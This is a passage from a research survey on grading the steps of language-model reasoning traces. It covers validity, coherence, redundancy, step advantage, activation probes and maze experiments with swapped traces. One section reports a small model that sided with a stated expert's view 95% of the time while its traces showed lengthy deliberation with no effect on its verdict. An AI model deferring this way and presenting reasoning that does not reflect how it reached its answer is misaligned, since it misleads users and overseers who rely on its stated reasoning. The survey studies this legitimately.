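Researchers use "valid" in two senses, which Lee and Hockenmaier trace to different kinds of task. In work on factual and commonsense questions, a step is usually valid if the earlier steps *entail* it, meaning that it must be true if they are. In mathematics, validity more often means *correctness*, such as accurate calculation. In the baker's trace with the wrong first step, "34 rolls at 2 dollars each bring in 68 dollars" is valid in the first sense because it follows from the line before it, but not in the second because the baker really takes in 72 dollars. Some researchers use a weaker version of entailment in which a step only has to avoid contradicting the earlier ones, so "The baker also sells coffee" would be valid.

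Entailment also needs a limit on distance. If entailment at any distance is enough, the one-line trace "The profit is 57 dollars" is valid, because the facts in the question entail it. The bare correct answer to any other mathematics problem is valid for the same reason. Stricter definitions therefore require the earlier steps to entail the new one *directly*. This requirement makes coherence part of validity, but logic alone doesn't determine how large a direct step may be. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of "A part of something is present in that something", from a collection of science explanations. One group of researchers marked this statement as a necessary step, and another marked it as unnecessary.

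### A deleted step and an idle one

The main objection to the validity view comes from deleting the second step of the baker's solution:

1. Three quarters of 48 is 36, so the baker sells 36 rolls.
2. 72 − 15 = 57, so the profit is 57 dollars.

Both lines are true, but someone reading in order can't see where the 72 came from without going back to the question and working out that 36 rolls at 2 dollars each make 72 dollars. Lee and Hockenmaier use a similar deletion as their example of a step that, like the premature subtraction, is valid but not coherent. A mechanical check of the arithmetic would miss the problem, because 72 − 15 is 57 wherever the 72 came from. The shortened trace would get a perfect score on both of Nwadike and colleagues' figures.

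A defender of validity can reply that nothing on the page justifies the 72, so the step is invalid after all. This is reasonable, but it gives up part of what made validity attractive, because whether a step is justified depends on what the reader can be expected to fill in, while the correctness of a calculation doesn't depend on the reader. The missing line is trivial here, but in a hard proof it may be the whole difficulty, and every statement in a solution that skips it with "it follows that" can still be true.

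A strict enough definition of validity can include coherence, but relevance is harder to include. Even the strictest standard of proof would accept an added step such as "48 is divisible by 6" when it doesn't help solve the problem. A grader who cares about such steps needs a second score for relevance.

Validity and redundancy together cover most of what Do and colleagues mean by relevance, since a step that misreads the price of flour is incorrect and an idle remark is redundant. They work less well for a trace made up entirely of true remarks about the number 48. A reader could delete redundant steps and still have a complete solution, but deleting these remarks would leave nothing. The trace fails because it lacks the necessary steps, and neither score measures missing steps. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, group omission with redundancy for a similar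 reason. In both cases, every step may look valid on its own while the trace as a whole is badly organized.

### Scores for redundancy and missing premises

Researchers who start from validity have brought both qualities back as additional scores or kinds of error. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* introduced ReasonEval, a family of trained graders that estimate three probabilities for each step. A step is positive if it is correct and makes progress, neutral if it is correct but makes none, and negative if it is incorrect. The scores are

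validity = *p*(positive) + *p*(neutral)

redundancy = *p*(neutral).

If the grader gave "48 is divisible by 6" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, its validity would be 0.9 and its redundancy 0.7. A whole trace gets the validity of its least valid step and the redundancy of its most redundant one. The grader has no class for a true step that lacks a premise, so it has to treat the jump to 72 as either correct or incorrect.

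Redundancy was much harder to detect than invalidity. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a grader ranks a randomly chosen flawed step as worse than a randomly chosen sound one, where 50% is chance. The best ReasonEval model reached 92.8% for invalid steps, but no version exceeded 72.2% for redundant ones. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, had macro-F1 scores of 61.0 for invalid steps and 54.2 for redundant ones. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the ambiguity of redundancy. Unfamiliar material can't explain ReasonEval's gap, because the redundant steps came from the same collection as its training data and the invalid ones did not. Graders built on models that did better on competition problems tended to be better at finding invalid steps, but not redundant ones.

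A further experiment casts some doubt on the idea that redundancy only affects efficiency. The researchers scored 10,000 worked solutions and trained a Mistral model on those left after removing either the least valid or the most redundant ones. The model solved 22.0% of competition problems with the validity filter and 21.8% with the redundancy filter, compared with 20.1% and 20.3% for random selections of the same sizes. So filtering out redundancy helped almost as much as filtering out errors. The two filters may have removed some of the same solutions, though, because ReasonEval tends to give higher redundancy scores to solutions with wrong answers.

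ReasonEval is still in use. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) used it to check that a method for shortening traces removed idle steps without making the remaining ones less valid.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, gave missing premises a category of their own. They started with correct solutions to competition problems and had GPT-4o rewrite them to introduce particular kinds of error. The benchmark has 6,216 items in nine classes, and three of the classes matter here:

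- **Redundancy:** The solution contains steps that a reader could remove without affecting its correctness.
- **Contradiction:** One step conflicts with another.
- **Missing premise:** The reasoning lacks an assumption or condition that it needs.

Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. The table gives scores out of 100, on a measure designed to offset any general tendency to accept or reject steps. The average above the last two models includes their scores.

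| Judge | Redundancy | Contradiction | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2 | 85.0 | 81.6 |
| 14 process reward models (average) | 50.5 | 58.1 | 54.4 |
| 7 open models prompted as judges (average) | 51.0 | 61.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 55.3 | 71.6 | 47.4 |

People did only slightly worse on missing premises than on contradictions. The models prompted as judges did 10 points worse on average, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B did 24 points worse. A judge can catch a contradiction by finding two statements that conflict, but to notice a missing premise, it has to work out what the step needs and check that nothing earlier supplies it.

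These models date from 2025 or before, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Ling and colleagues tested four small or fast models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 200 items from each of the benchmark's three broad groups. The models located the first error in 71–77% of items in the group with contradictions and false statements, but only 48–59% in the group with missing premises. The second group also includes subtly altered statements, so missing premises may not account for the whole difference. The share of steps labeled correctly hardly differed between the two groups and was never above 86%. A judge that accepted every step would do about as well, because about 84% of the steps in the full benchmark are sound.

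### One skill or two?

In an early version of their survey, Lee and Hockenmaier used Song and colleagues' results to examine whether a judge that is good at one criterion is also good at another. They used the contradiction scores to measure skill at judging validity and the missing-premise scores to measure skill at judging coherence. The two were highly correlated across judges, and Lee and Hockenmaier concluded that the ability very likely transfers. The link between judging validity and judging utility was weaker, and the link between validity and groundedness on commonsense questions was weaker still.

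Lee and Hockenmaier warn that a high correlation doesn't make two criteria duplicates, so this correlation is weaker evidence for treating coherence as part of validity than it seems. It shows that judges that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the other, but not whether the same steps fail both. Students who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry, mostly because some students are better at mathematics in general, even though the subjects are different. Similarly, a stronger model will tend to be better at finding every kind of error.

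A correlation also does not show that the two tasks are equally hard. If every judge scored exactly 10 points lower on missing premises than on contradictions, the correlation would still be 1. The strength of the correlation depends on which judges are included. In Song and colleagues' published scores, it is 0.92 across the 14 process reward models but only 0.55 across the seven open models prompted as judges. Seven is a small sample, but these models most closely resemble the model judges that people now use to grade relevance and coherence.

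The missing-premise class is also an imperfect stand-in for coherence, because it can include two kinds of omission. A solution that divides both sides of an equation by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 lacks a premise, and its conclusion may be false as a result, so the omission is an error of validity. The jump to 72 in the baker's trace leaves out a line but makes nothing false. Part of the class's correlation with contradictions may therefore come from validity errors. Separating validity from coherence would require human labels for both on the same steps.

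### Rules on gaps

Whether a gap counts as an error depends on the instructions given to the judge. Some of the strictest are in *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 398 theorems from recent research papers in theoretical computer science. A model has to prove each theorem in ordinary mathematical prose. The verifier that criticizes drafts must find a positive justification for every "load-bearing" step, and an uncertain step is "never given the benefit of the doubt for looking routine or standard". For the final score, GPT-5.5 grades the proof three times, and the proof must pass at least twice. The grading instructions include checking that the proof establishes each result before using it and that its parts fit together. A proof therefore has to be coherent to pass, but relevance matters little, because a true remark that the proof doesn't depend on does no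 harm.

A strict rule rejects proofs that skip over their main difficulty, but it may also reject sound proofs that skip only a routine calculation. Yang and colleagues report evidence on whether the verifier accepts wrong proofs, but not on how many sound proofs it rejects. One of them read ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. That is encouraging, though it would happen about 35% of the time even if one accepted proof in ten were wrong.

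Other graders are more tolerant of omitted justification. The prompt that Ling and colleagues gave their step verifiers covers errors and redundancy but has no rule about such omissions, so how they are judged depends on the model. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) grades coherence separately on a five-point scale. Reasoning with minor omissions in its transitions still gets a 4, and reasoning with one notable unexplained transition gets a 3. Only reasoning that is disjointed, contradicts itself or relies on information that never appeared gets a 1.

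Without its second step, the baker's solution would probably fail under the strict rule, lose a point or two under the clinical rubric, and pass under a rule that penalizes only false statements. These verdicts would differ even if all three judges understood the solution equally well. When a judge and a human grader disagree about a step like this, they may be following different rules, and a low agreement score doesn't show whether that is the cause or the judge lacks mathematical ability.

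### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof for gaps automatically. The user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every inference follows, by fixed rules, from the assumptions or from something already proved, so a proof that lacks a necessary premise fails. Nwadike and colleagues prefer this kind of check, and it is about as good as a check can be for the validity of the inferences.

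But Lean checks only the theorem someone has typed in, which may not be the one they meant. Yang and colleagues had models translate their 398 theorems into Lean, and kept a translation only if Lean accepted it as well formed and it then passed two more checks. One check translated it back into English to compare it with the original, and the other looked for trivial or empty versions. Only 221 translations survived the whole process, and Yang and colleagues still call them provisional. A proof of the wrong theorem can be valid at every step, but it is not grounded in the question, which is part of being relevant.

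Lean also accepts a proof that contains an unnecessary lemma. Software can find unused lemmas by tracing which ones the final theorem depends on, but checking whether the proof needed a lemma it uses is much harder. For example, the baker's solution could first calculate that 12 rolls remain unsold and then subtract 12 from 48 to get 36. Later steps rely on this detour, but a shorter solution skips it.

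A machine check also does not guarantee that a person can follow the argument. Lean has commands that search for a proof of a routine claim and fill in the details, so an author can leave out steps that a reader would want to see. A formal version of the baker's problem could establish the profit of 57 dollars with a single command that does all the arithmetic. Lean would accept this proof, but it would not show a student where the 57 came from.

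## Judging a step by its effect on the answer

A grader who checks validity treats a trace as an argument for someone to read, but a trace is also part of the model's computation. The model generates each token from all the text before it, so every step becomes input to the rest of the trace and to the answer. A third way to judge a step is therefore by how much it changes the answer the model goes on to give. Researchers can measure that change by running the model many times from just before the step and from just after it, and the measured effect often differs from what the step's wording suggests.

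Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give an example from a competition geometry problem. Step 220 of a long trace suggests that the problem may have been set up wrongly and proposes a check. Step 305 suggests that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. A grader would probably rate the two steps alike for relevance and coherence, because both are ordinary expressions of doubt. But step 220 had no effect on the chance that the model would end with the answer it eventually gave, while step 305 uncovered a sign error in the placement of the point and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

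A trace can also contain a lot of apparent deliberation that has no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, 100 anecdotes from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had clearly sided against the author in every case. With a plain prompt, 58% of the model's traces contained at least one step that clearly shifted its likely verdict. When the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the author was not in the wrong, the model's verdict matched the expert's 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces contained such a step. These traces still averaged about 16 steps, and the one that Du and colleagues print includes a long discussion of intentions and consequences.

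If grading is meant to find out how a model reached its answer, or which steps training should reinforce, these results are a strong reason to measure each step's effect on the answer directly. That effect doesn't depend on a grader's opinion of how much a writer may leave out, and a model can't produce it just by adding phrases that sound relevant.

### Value, Q-value and advantage

Du and colleagues measure the effect of a step with three quantities from reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the question together with the steps so far, and let *a* be the next step. A reward *r* is 1 if the finished trace meets some condition and 0 if it doesn't. Then

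value: *V*(*s*) = E[*r* | *s*]

Q-value: *Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* | *s*, *a*]

advantage: *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

The value is the probability that the model, continuing from *s*, earns the reward. The Q-value is that probability after the model has taken step *a*, and the advantage is the Q-value minus the value. For step 305 of the geometry trace, the value is 0.52, the Q-value is 0.94 and the advantage is 0.42. For step 220, the advantage is 0.

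The reward can be given when the final answer is correct, or when it matches the answer in the original trace. Du and colleagues mostly use matching, and call the resulting measure self-advantage, because they want to know what led the model to its answer. The choice matters when that answer is wrong. In the baker's trace that opens with "three quarters of 48 is 34" and ends with a profit of 53 dollars, the false first step makes 53 more likely and the correct answer, 57, less likely, so the step has a positive self-advantage but a negative advantage for correctness.

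Researchers can't read these probabilities directly from the model, so they estimate them by cutting the trace at a given point, having the model finish it many times, and counting how often it earns the reward. Suppose 40 of 50 continuations from the baker's question alone end in 57, and 45 of 50 do after step 1. The estimated advantage of step 1 is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. But the standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so a step with no effect could easily produce it. In a trace with hundreds of steps, many would seem to matter by chance.

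Du and colleagues reduce this noise by assuming that the value stays level for stretches of the trace and changes in occasional jumps. This lets them pool the continuations from all the steps on either side of a jump, and 25 steps provide 1,250 continuations. They call a step *consequential* if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump exceeds 0.1, in either direction, and if they can locate the jump at that one step. When they applied the method to half of the continuations, between 97% and 99% of the jumps it found reappeared in the other half, compared with 10–36% when they tested each step separately. The method handles gradual change less well. In simulations where the value climbed evenly over five steps, it usually attributed the whole climb to one of them.

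The advantages of the steps in a trace sum to the value at the end minus the value at the start, because the Q-value of each step is the value at the start of the next. If a model gets the baker's problem right 98% of the time, the advantages in a correct solution sum to only 0.02. Large advantages can therefore occur only where the model might have reached a different answer. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found that nearly all traces on hard competition problems had at least one consequential step, while traces on grade-school problems had one less often.

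### Other comparisons

Advantage compares a step with what the model would usually write at that point. Other researchers use different comparisons, and the choice affects which steps seem important.

*ReCEval* (2023) uses conditional V-information. In ordinary information theory, the steps about the baker add nothing to the question, because the question already determines the profit. V-information counts only what a predictor from some limited family, V, can extract. The gain from step *s*ᵢ toward the predicted answer *â* is

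gain(*s*ᵢ) = log *p*(*â* | *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ) − log *p*(*â* | *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that such a predictor gives the answer. A low gain suggests that the step is redundant, and a whole trace gets the score of its least informative step. Because of the logarithms, the measure depends on ratios. A rise from 0.52 to 0.94 is a gain of 0.85 bits, but so is a rise from 0.010 to 0.018, where the advantage would be only 0.008.

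*Think or Not?* (2025) measures how far a step narrows the range of likely answers. It calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for the candidate answers *a*ₖ after each step, and takes the drop as the step's information gain:

*H*ᵢ = −Σₖ *P*(*a*ₖ | *Q*, *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ) log *P*(*a*ₖ | *Q*, *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ)

Δ*I*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ₋₁ − *H*ᵢ

Here *Q* is the question. This measure can miss a reversal in the model's answer. If a step moves the model from 90% confidence in the right answer and 10% in a wrong one to 10% and 90%, the entropy stays the same and the gain is 0. A second version of the score avoids this problem by tracking only the correct answer.

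Information measures also give no credit for dead ends. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) discusses a trace in which the model tries an approach, abandons it and returns to where it was. The detour has a gain of zero or less, which the paper considers correct because the detour contributes nothing to the final answer. Someone grading for relevance might disagree, since ruling out a plausible approach can be a sensible part of solving a problem.

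Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare whole distributions of final answers. For a sentence *S*, they have the model write 100 continuations that keep *S*, which produce answers *A*, and 100 from just before it. In the second group the model writes some sentence *T* in that position and produces answers *A*′. If *T* merely rephrases *S*, the comparison reveals little about *S*, so they keep only the continuations where the two differ in meaning:

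counterfactual importance(*S*) = *D*ₖₗ[*p*(*A*′ | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*ₖₗ[*p* ‖ *q*] = Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)) is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Two sentences count as different in meaning if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below the median for the dataset. Du and colleagues object that a divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model toward or away from the answer of interest. They add that when a model nearly always writes the same sentence at some point, there are few different sentences to compare it with.

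Bogdan and colleagues applied their measure to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one right and one wrong for each of ten competition problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. When they instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations had the largest effect. A plausible explanation is that once a plan is written, the model will do the calculation in nearly every continuation, but it can't give the answer until it has done so. Forced answers measure what the model can answer at that point, rather than what it would answer if it kept reasoning. *Think or Not?* uses forced answers, so its scores aren't directly comparable with advantages.

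Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replace a step with a bad one and see whether the answer survives. They adapt definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let *S* be a trace, *y* the correct answer and *q* the question. Let *S*′ be a trace that keeps the steps before step *t*, puts a corrupted version in its place and then continues from there. The notation do(*S*) means that the experimenter imposes *S* on the model:

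probability of sufficiency: *P*(*A* under do(*S*) = *y* | *A* ≠ *y*, *q*)

probability of necessity: *P*(*A* under do(*S*′) ≠ *y* | *A* = *y*, *S*, *q*)

probability of both: *P*(*A* under do(*S*) = *y* and *A* under do(*S*′) ≠ *y*)

A trace is sufficient if imposing it would have turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a step is necessary if corrupting it would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the intact trace always leads to the right answer, the probability that both hold is 1 minus the probability of a right answer after the corruption. For example, if we corrupt the baker's multiplication and the model still reaches the right answer in 3 of 10 continuations, the step scores 0.7, even if its advantage was close to 0.

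Yu and colleagues used these scores to prune traces. On grade-school problems, one version of their method cut the average trace from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. On competition problems from the AIME, it cut the average only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The procedure takes the correct answer as an input, so the gain in accuracy probably overstates what pruning would do on new problems. The scores also depend on the text, because a second model considers each altered trace's coherence as well as its answer when deciding whether the trace is acceptable.

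### Predicting advantage from the text

If a step's wording revealed its effect on the answer, a judge could skip the continuations, which take a lot of compute. Du and colleagues tested whether it does, using 30 mathematics problems from each of six sets: the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, the 2023 AMC contest, MATH500 and GSM8K. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote ten solutions per problem, or 1,800 per model, with their long "thinking" mode off. The smallest model also worked through three of the sets with thinking on. The researchers split the traces at blank lines and ran 50 continuations from every step.

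For the smallest model without thinking, only 1.8% of steps were consequential, or 2.3% on the AMC problems. With thinking on, about 0.5% were. In traces that reached the right answer, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the steps most likely to be consequential for the models without thinking. In traces that reached a wrong answer, the most likely step was the statement of the final answer, which suggests that the model often produced its wrong answer at the last moment instead of building toward it.

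Four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters then served as judges. Each received the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step, and estimated that step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues ranked the steps by the size of the estimate and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is high if the consequential steps come near the top of the ranking, and a random ranking would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of random continuations. Du and colleagues estimated a realistic ceiling of about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict labels based on the other half. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of that ceiling. On the AMC problems, it scored a sixth of the ceiling.

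They also trained the same four models as critics, using four fifths of the data from the other five problem sets. The table shows how the critics did on the remaining fifth. The precision rows give the share of a critic's highest-ranked 0.5% of steps that were really consequential.

| Measure | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, trained critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
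| Area under the curve, noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in the top 0.5%, trained critics | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Precision in the top 0.5%, noise ceiling | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

The critics recovered about half of the available signal in wrong-answer traces but only 10–20% in right-answer traces, and larger critics did little better than small ones. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in traces from the 8-billion-parameter model. They conclude that the text of correct solutions contains much less information about which steps matter than the text of incorrect ones. In a correct solution, a consequential step would be the point where the model discovered how to solve the problem.

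Part of the contrast may arise because wrong-answer traces often have a consequential step where the model gives its answer, and a critic can learn to flag such statements without understanding the mathematics. The contrast also depends on the reward. When Du and colleagues used advantage for correctness instead of self-advantage, the critics' scores were lower overall, but relative to chance they did at least as well on right-answer traces as on wrong-answer ones. Scores on this version of the task also rose with critic size, from 0.028 to 0.092.

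The low scores don't show that the judges would be bad at grading relevance. Du and colleagues asked them to predict how one small model would behave, without showing them any of its other continuations. An experienced mathematics teacher might do badly at this too. None of the judges was among the strongest models available in 2026, and apart from the AMC problems, all the critics' training and test data came from 150 problems. The two steps in the geometry example sound similar, but the model had misplaced a point, and the suspicion about point A was right about where the error was. A judge that redid the calculation would have had good reason to prefer it to the vague suspicion about the setup.

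### Importance in a model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token, may reveal more about a step's importance than a judge can tell from the words. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, using five open reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems. They treat a step as important if the model can't do without it. For each correct trace, they looked for a short selection of steps that was sufficient, meaning that the model gave the right answer in at least four of five attempts when made to answer straight after those steps. The selection also had to be something the model might plausibly have written. Otherwise, "The profit is 57 dollars" alone would pass.

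They removed steps one at a time in three different orders. An order based on how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the model left 18–31% of the steps, depending on the model and problem set. A random order left 22–33%. The order Gemini 2.5 Pro chose after reading the trace left 31–43% and did worse than the random order in all ten combinations of model and problem set. The random method had the advantage of trying to remove every step, which takes longer, but the judge's result is still poor.

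Nikankin and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that take a step's activations as input, to tell important steps from removable ones. The probes were right 80–84% of the time on balanced data, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini, given the same task and the text, was right at most 60% of the time. The activations at a step depend only on that step and the text before it, so they carry information about the step's importance before the model writes the later steps that will use it.

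In another experiment, they gave one model's traces to a different model, which had only the text to work from. A probe on the reading model's activations predicted which steps mattered to the writing model about as well as a probe on the writing model's own activations. So the text does contain most of the information about importance, at least for a reader that can extract it. The comparison with Gemini was also uneven, because the probes learned from many labeled steps and Gemini had only a prompt. ModernBERT, a small text model that was also trained, scored better than Gemini but worse than the probes. The results support the claim that today's judges don't report importance well when asked, but not the stronger claim that the text doesn't reveal it.

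Other work suggests that activations contain information that the finished trace doesn't use. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) intervened on the activations at individual trace tokens and measured the effect on what the model wrote next. It could recover the correct answer even from some traces that ended in a wrong one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extracted a pattern from the activations of a question's own trace and added it while the model answered directly. The model then answered correctly more often than it had with the written trace, and used far fewer tokens.

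*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed a step in traces by Gemma-2-9B and sorted 21,238 continuations by what the model did next, such as bypassing the change or carrying the error forward. On balanced data, probes predicted the outcome 13–29 points better than always guessing the most common one. The paper links a step's causal role to task difficulty, which fits Du and colleagues' finding that consequential steps are more common on harder problems.

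### Traces swapped between problems

A more radical objection to reading traces is that their content may not matter at all. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes, where the task was to find a path between two cells in a 30 × 30 grid with walls. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly expands the cell with the lowest sum of the distance traveled so far and an estimate of the distance left. Each line of a trace records that the algorithm has added a cell to its list of candidates or finished with one, along with the two distances. A program can therefore replay the trace line by line and detect any illegal move.

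The models used a small Qwen architecture, cut down to about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random weights and trained on 500,000 mazes. Some models trained on only the maze and the correct path, and others also had the correct A\* trace. A third group had traces swapped at random between mazes, so the trace before each correct path came from a different maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the other two types are more like caves.

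| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

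Models trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct traces in nine of ten comparisons, though they never produced a valid trace for the maze they were solving. On Wilson mazes, both did far better than models trained without traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues retrained the Searchformer models from different random weights, those trained on swapped traces still did better, solving 86.8% of Searchformer mazes compared with 64.9%. The advantage also remained after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths, when the Wilson model trained on swapped traces solved 99.5% of Wilson mazes and the one trained on correct traces solved 89.6%.

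A swapped trace is coherent but irrelevant, because each line follows from the ones before it but they describe a different problem. It is unclear why such a trace should help. When only some of the training traces were swapped, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the proportion approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a model trained only on swapped traces learns to ignore their content and uses the extra tokens for computation, while a model trained on a mixture can't separate the relevant traces from the swapped ones.

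Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build a general argument on these results. They say that researchers should stop calling the tokens before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking", and that users shouldn't take a plausible trace as a reason to trust the answer. They propose to see a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task *T*, some added text *PA* makes a correct solution more likely:

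*P*(the model solves *T* given *T* + *PA*) > *P*(the model solves *T* given *T* alone)

This inequality can hold even if *PA* makes no sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues also draw on their work training larger pretrained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions. Those models did better when trained on incorrect traces paired with correct answers than on correct traces. In one study, DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the most useful for training another model, but human participants found them the hardest to interpret. In another, showing people a trace made them more likely to accept the answer, whether or not the answer was right.

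Their position is narrower than the phrase "Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens" in their title may suggest. They accept that some passages may be interpretable as reasoning but say that users can't rely on this. They exclude tool calls, which need a definite meaning outside the model, and they don't object to research on how the tokens help the model. Du and colleagues' results also count against the stronger view that the content of traces never matters. A suspicion about the right point in a diagram raised the chance of one answer by 42 percentage points, while a vague suspicion had no effect.

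### A necessary step with no advantage

Du and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using advantage to measure quality. Suppose a model is so reliable at evaluating logical expressions that it reaches the right answer from any point in its trace. A step that works out part of an expression has an advantage of 0, because the model would have worked it out anyway. But the solution needs that step, and a different result there might have changed the answer.

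In the baker's trace, the multiplication that produces the 72 has an advantage of 0 for a model that always gets the problem right. The remark that 48 is divisible by 6 would also have an advantage of 0, because neither step changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Advantage therefore can't separate the two by relevance, though a teacher would keep the multiplication and cross out the remark.

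Du and colleagues derive a formula that partly repairs this. Let π be the probability that the model writes step *a* at that point. The advantage of *a* over the *other* steps the model might have written is

*A*(*s*, *a*) / (1 − π)

Suppose the model writes the multiplication 95% of the time and then always gets 57, but fails whenever it writes something else. The value before the step is 0.95 and the Q-value is 1, so the ordinary advantage is only 0.05. The corrected figure is 0.05 / (1 − 0.95) = 1, which reflects how much the solution depends on the step. Du and colleagues didn't test this version because it requires a way to decide when two differently worded steps are the same. The correction also fails when π is exactly 1, since there are no alternatives to compare. An experimenter then has to impose a bad step, as Yu and colleagues do.

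Du and colleagues think zero advantage correctly shows that the step added nothing to what one could already predict about the model, and they recommend the measure for problems at the edge of a model's ability. Advantage is a reasonable measure if the aim is to explain the model's behavior, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether a judge of relevance is right.

The same point applies to one of their broader findings. In 24% of the smallest model's traces, the value for correctness was confidently above one half from the first step onward, and turning on thinking raised this share to 61%. They take this to mean that thinking helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the value at the first step comes from continuations in which the model still writes out its reasoning, often over hundreds of steps. A high starting value shows that the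 model will probably reach the correct answer, but it may need all that reasoning to do so.

### Dependence on the model

A step's advantage depends on the model that continues from it. A hint about point A in a half-finished solution might decide the outcome for a weak model and make no difference to a strong one that would have found the error anyway. The step's relevance to a person checking the solution is the same in both cases, because it depends on the problem and the argument rather than on the model. Earlier work on step rewards sometimes let one model complete another's traces, but Du and colleagues avoided this because the values may not carry over between models.

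Nikankin and colleagues' results suggest that importance depends less on the model than this implies, since one model's activations predicted importance for another so well. But they measured whether a model could do without a step, which is more relevant to the argument than advantage is. Their five models were also fairly similar, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, and they kept only problems that a model couldn't usually solve without a reasoning trace. Models would probably agree less on problems that are trivial for one and hard for another.

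A step can also affect the answer without justifying it. If a model guesses a number that happens to be right and then sticks to it, the guess may have the largest advantage in the trace. A false step that cancels an earlier error may too. Neither step is much use to someone who wants to learn from the solution or check it.

### From mazes to written mathematics

The maze results come from models that had never seen ordinary language. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a larger, pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A\* traces written in English. Correct traces now did better than swapped ones on all five types of maze. The gap was small on Wilson mazes (100.0% against 98.0%) and large on depth-first mazes (99.3% against 76.6%). Training on paths alone gave 99.7% and 78.2%, so the swapped traces did not help on either.

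Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main experiment, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the same model before training, which solved only 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But training without any traces produced nearly all of that improvement. For this model, traces helped on unfamiliar depth-first mazes only when they were about the right maze, as one would expect if their content mattered. The results are preliminary, and the model's earlier training may have included maze problems, so they don't settle the matter either.

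Even if a model can learn to benefit from irrelevant text, a model trained on sensible text may still use its meaning. The experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues is a closer comparison for long mathematical traces. Kambhampati and colleagues cite it as support because training on false calculations still helped. But training on shuffled steps didn't help, so coherence did matter to that model.

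## Why good steps and right answers come apart

The maze experiments deliberately separated the correctness of the steps from the correctness of the answer. In ordinary solutions, too, one is sometimes right when the other is wrong. If a false step nearly always led to a wrong answer, checking the answer would catch most bad reasoning, and step grades would only help to locate the fault. How much step grades add therefore depends on how often, and why, false steps still lead to a right answer.

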